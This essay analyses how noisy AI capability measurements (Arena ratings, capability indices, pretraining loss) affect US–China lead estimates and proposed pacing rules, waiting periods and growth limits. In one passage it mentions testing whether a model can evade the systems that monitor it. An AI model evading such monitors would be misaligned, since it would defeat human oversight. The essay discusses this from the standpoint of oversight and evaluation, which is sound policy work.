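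Claims about national leads often rest on a single leaderboard. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI wrote in its 2026 AI Index that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. It supported this with Arena ratings, on which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026.

A percentage gap between Arena ratings means little, because the scale has no natural zero. The leaders are rated about 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the same gap would be 1.6%, but the predicted votes would not change. It is more useful to say that users would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 votes.

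Converting the lead into months makes it easier to compare with other evidence. The leading ratings rose by about 14 points a month between 2023 and early 2026, so a 40-point lead is about three months. At the slower pace of autumn 2026, when the top rating rose 20 points in eleven weeks, the same lead would be about five months.

That spring, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The tests covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and some were not public. From the results, CAISI made its own estimate that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

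Luck can't explain the difference between three months and eight. The United States has more models near the top, so comparing the best from each country favors the American one slightly, but by perhaps three points out of 40. The estimates differ because they measure different things, and two models can please Arena's users almost equally while one is much better at finding software flaws. Chinese labs may also have tuned more for public tests, although we can't tell from the figures alone. CAISI's estimate also has weaknesses. It covers one company's model, while Stanford used whichever Chinese model had the highest rating. The department that houses CAISI also administers the export controls on AI chips, so it has an interest in the result.

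Officials should use a central estimate from tests of the relevant skills, here closer to eight months than three, to judge whether a subsidy or an export control has preserved a lead. They should plan for the shorter lag when preparing for foreign hackers to have a tool as good as today's best American model.

### Rules that start with a measurement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits against full self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to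 pace the frontier*, quotes the trigger for it as "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities".

Measurements of whether a model advances the frontier are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on its public index, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. That range covers almost half a year of progress at the recent rate of about 14 points a year. The interval extends 4.4 points above the score and 2.5 below it. A rule based only on the central score ignores the possibility that the model is more capable than its score suggests, which is the error that matters for danger.

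A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the rule through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because a lab carries on with its best earlier model, which is only slightly weaker. If a jump was luck, the earlier model is about as good as the new one, so the lab loses almost nothing by waiting. That justifies a low threshold for triggering the wait, close to the upper end of the range.

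The same fact limits what the rule can achieve. Amodei hopes that pacing will gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not. Häggström considers a 14-day wait almost worthless because it is so short. These critics object to the length of the wait, but a longer wait would make the accuracy of the trigger more important, since each false alarm would cause a longer needless delay.

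A trigger also reverses the labs' incentives. A company that wants first place on Arena publishes the best of several results, but one that wants to avoid a 90-day wait has reason to report the worst. The lowest of four equally good results is about one standard error too low on average. With 2 points of noise, that hides nearly two months of progress at Anthropic's old rate. A lab could also split one large step into two small ones, so that neither model counts as "much stronger" than the last. A government can prevent such splitting by measuring each model against the last one that went through the wait. It can prevent selective reporting only if someone outside the lab runs the tests, or at least sees every run.

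The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the government do more than wait. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies. Two rival bills rely on independent verification organisations instead.

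A growth rate is noisier than a score. Suppose the bound were twice Anthropic's old trend, or 27 points a year, and a lab was still improving at the old 13.6. If an official calculated the lab's growth from two models released two months apart, with 2 points of noise in each score, the standard error would be 17 points a year, and the lab would appear to break the limit about one time in five. Fitting a line through four models over six months would cut the standard error to 5.4 points and the false alarms to less than one in a hundred. Because that takes half a year, a bound on growth can restrain a lab that has sped up permanently but can't catch a sudden jump. The draft provides emergency orders for sudden jumps, which the Commerce Secretary could use almost at once. Most of its other measures would start after 18 months.

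Inputs such as computing are easier to measure than abilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all the computing it uses and disclose what share goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, that share is 66% without pacing and 20% with it. They argue that strong auditing could hold the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. A limit on this share doesn't depend on chance variation in test scores, but it controls ability only indirectly. A lab that found a much better training method could leap ahead without exceeding the limit.

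### Which measure could carry a rule

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a different measure, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Labs train a model to predict text before they train it to solve problems or act as an assistant. Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they understand and can monitor their models well enough.

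A regulator worried about noise might prefer to measure loss, because a lab can compute it over so much text that luck has little effect on the result. But the published trend still contains a jump that needs explaining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity, a common way to express loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR estimated that the comparable speed-up on Anthropic's capability index was about twofold. The two figures cover different labs and different measures, so nobody can convert one into the other. Still, a regulator could get very different warnings about the same year from a limit on loss and a limit on index scores.

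Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. A lab can shift the number by changing how it trains or tests. A cap might also push labs towards smaller pretrained models with more training afterwards, which could be less safe.

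Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet are his clearest evidence for the first drawback. Their losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The three-point step could be mostly noise, but the full ten-point gain equals almost nine months of progress at Anthropic's old rate, and a limit on loss would not have detected any of it. OpenAI's models show the same pattern in the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from Kaplan's article.

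| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A government that fears missing a dangerous model needs an upper bound, so although a low loss is a good reason to examine a model closely, a high loss doesn't show that the model is safe.

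Kaplan would keep sharing loss data and add three measures: a capability index taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would have caught all three Sonnets, though its intervals are several points wide. The second is closest to the harm a government wants to prevent, so it needs the least guesswork about b. The third is the least precise, judging by METR's work at Anthropic, where reasonable analyses of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A rule could let any one of the three trigger a closer look but require two to agree before anything expensive happens. Anthropic has an interest here, since its models do well on the index it built. The height of its loss curve also can't be compared with OpenAI's, because each lab measures loss on its own data.

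### One result or two

A second measurement is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. In the Mythos Preview example, one result gave a 7% chance that the model was 5 points above the line. An equally noisy and independent second result of 5.8 would raise that chance to about 16%, while a result of 1 point would lower it to about 1%. The second measurement is useful to the safety official because the higher result would confirm the month of safety tests and the lower one would end it. Neither result would be enough for the subsidy official, who needs a 75% chance.

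The case for acting at once is strongest when the consequences of delay can't be reversed. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't take them back. A lab that uses a model in its own research benefits immediately. Careful outside assessments are also slow. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, longer than a 60-day wait, and by the time such a study ends the model may have a successor. Sometimes only the lab can measure a jump, because outsiders don't have access to the model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's curves include three unreleased models, and that the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2.

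However, the more tests an agency runs, the more false alarms it will get. Suppose it runs ten independent tests of dangerous abilities on every new model, and each gives a false alarm 5% of the time. About 40% of harmless models would fail at least one test. If the agency required a second, independent test to confirm each failure, only about 2.5% would have a confirmed failure. Labs and legislators would soon stop taking unconfirmed alarms seriously, and a government that had cancelled contracts or banned models because of them would have trouble acting on a real one. Subsidies, long contracts and announcements about national leads can nearly always wait a few weeks, and a government that acts too early will find it hard to recover its money or reputation.

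For dangerous abilities, it is better to let one result trigger a short hold and to get the second result during it. Lawmakers then have to decide what happens if the second result doesn't arrive in time. If the hold expires, a lab gains by being slow to give evaluators access. If it lasts until the model passes a test, the lab has a strong reason to help, but an understaffed agency could block a harmless model for months. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors can start work on the day a model finishes training, a hold of a few weeks could be enough for the second test.
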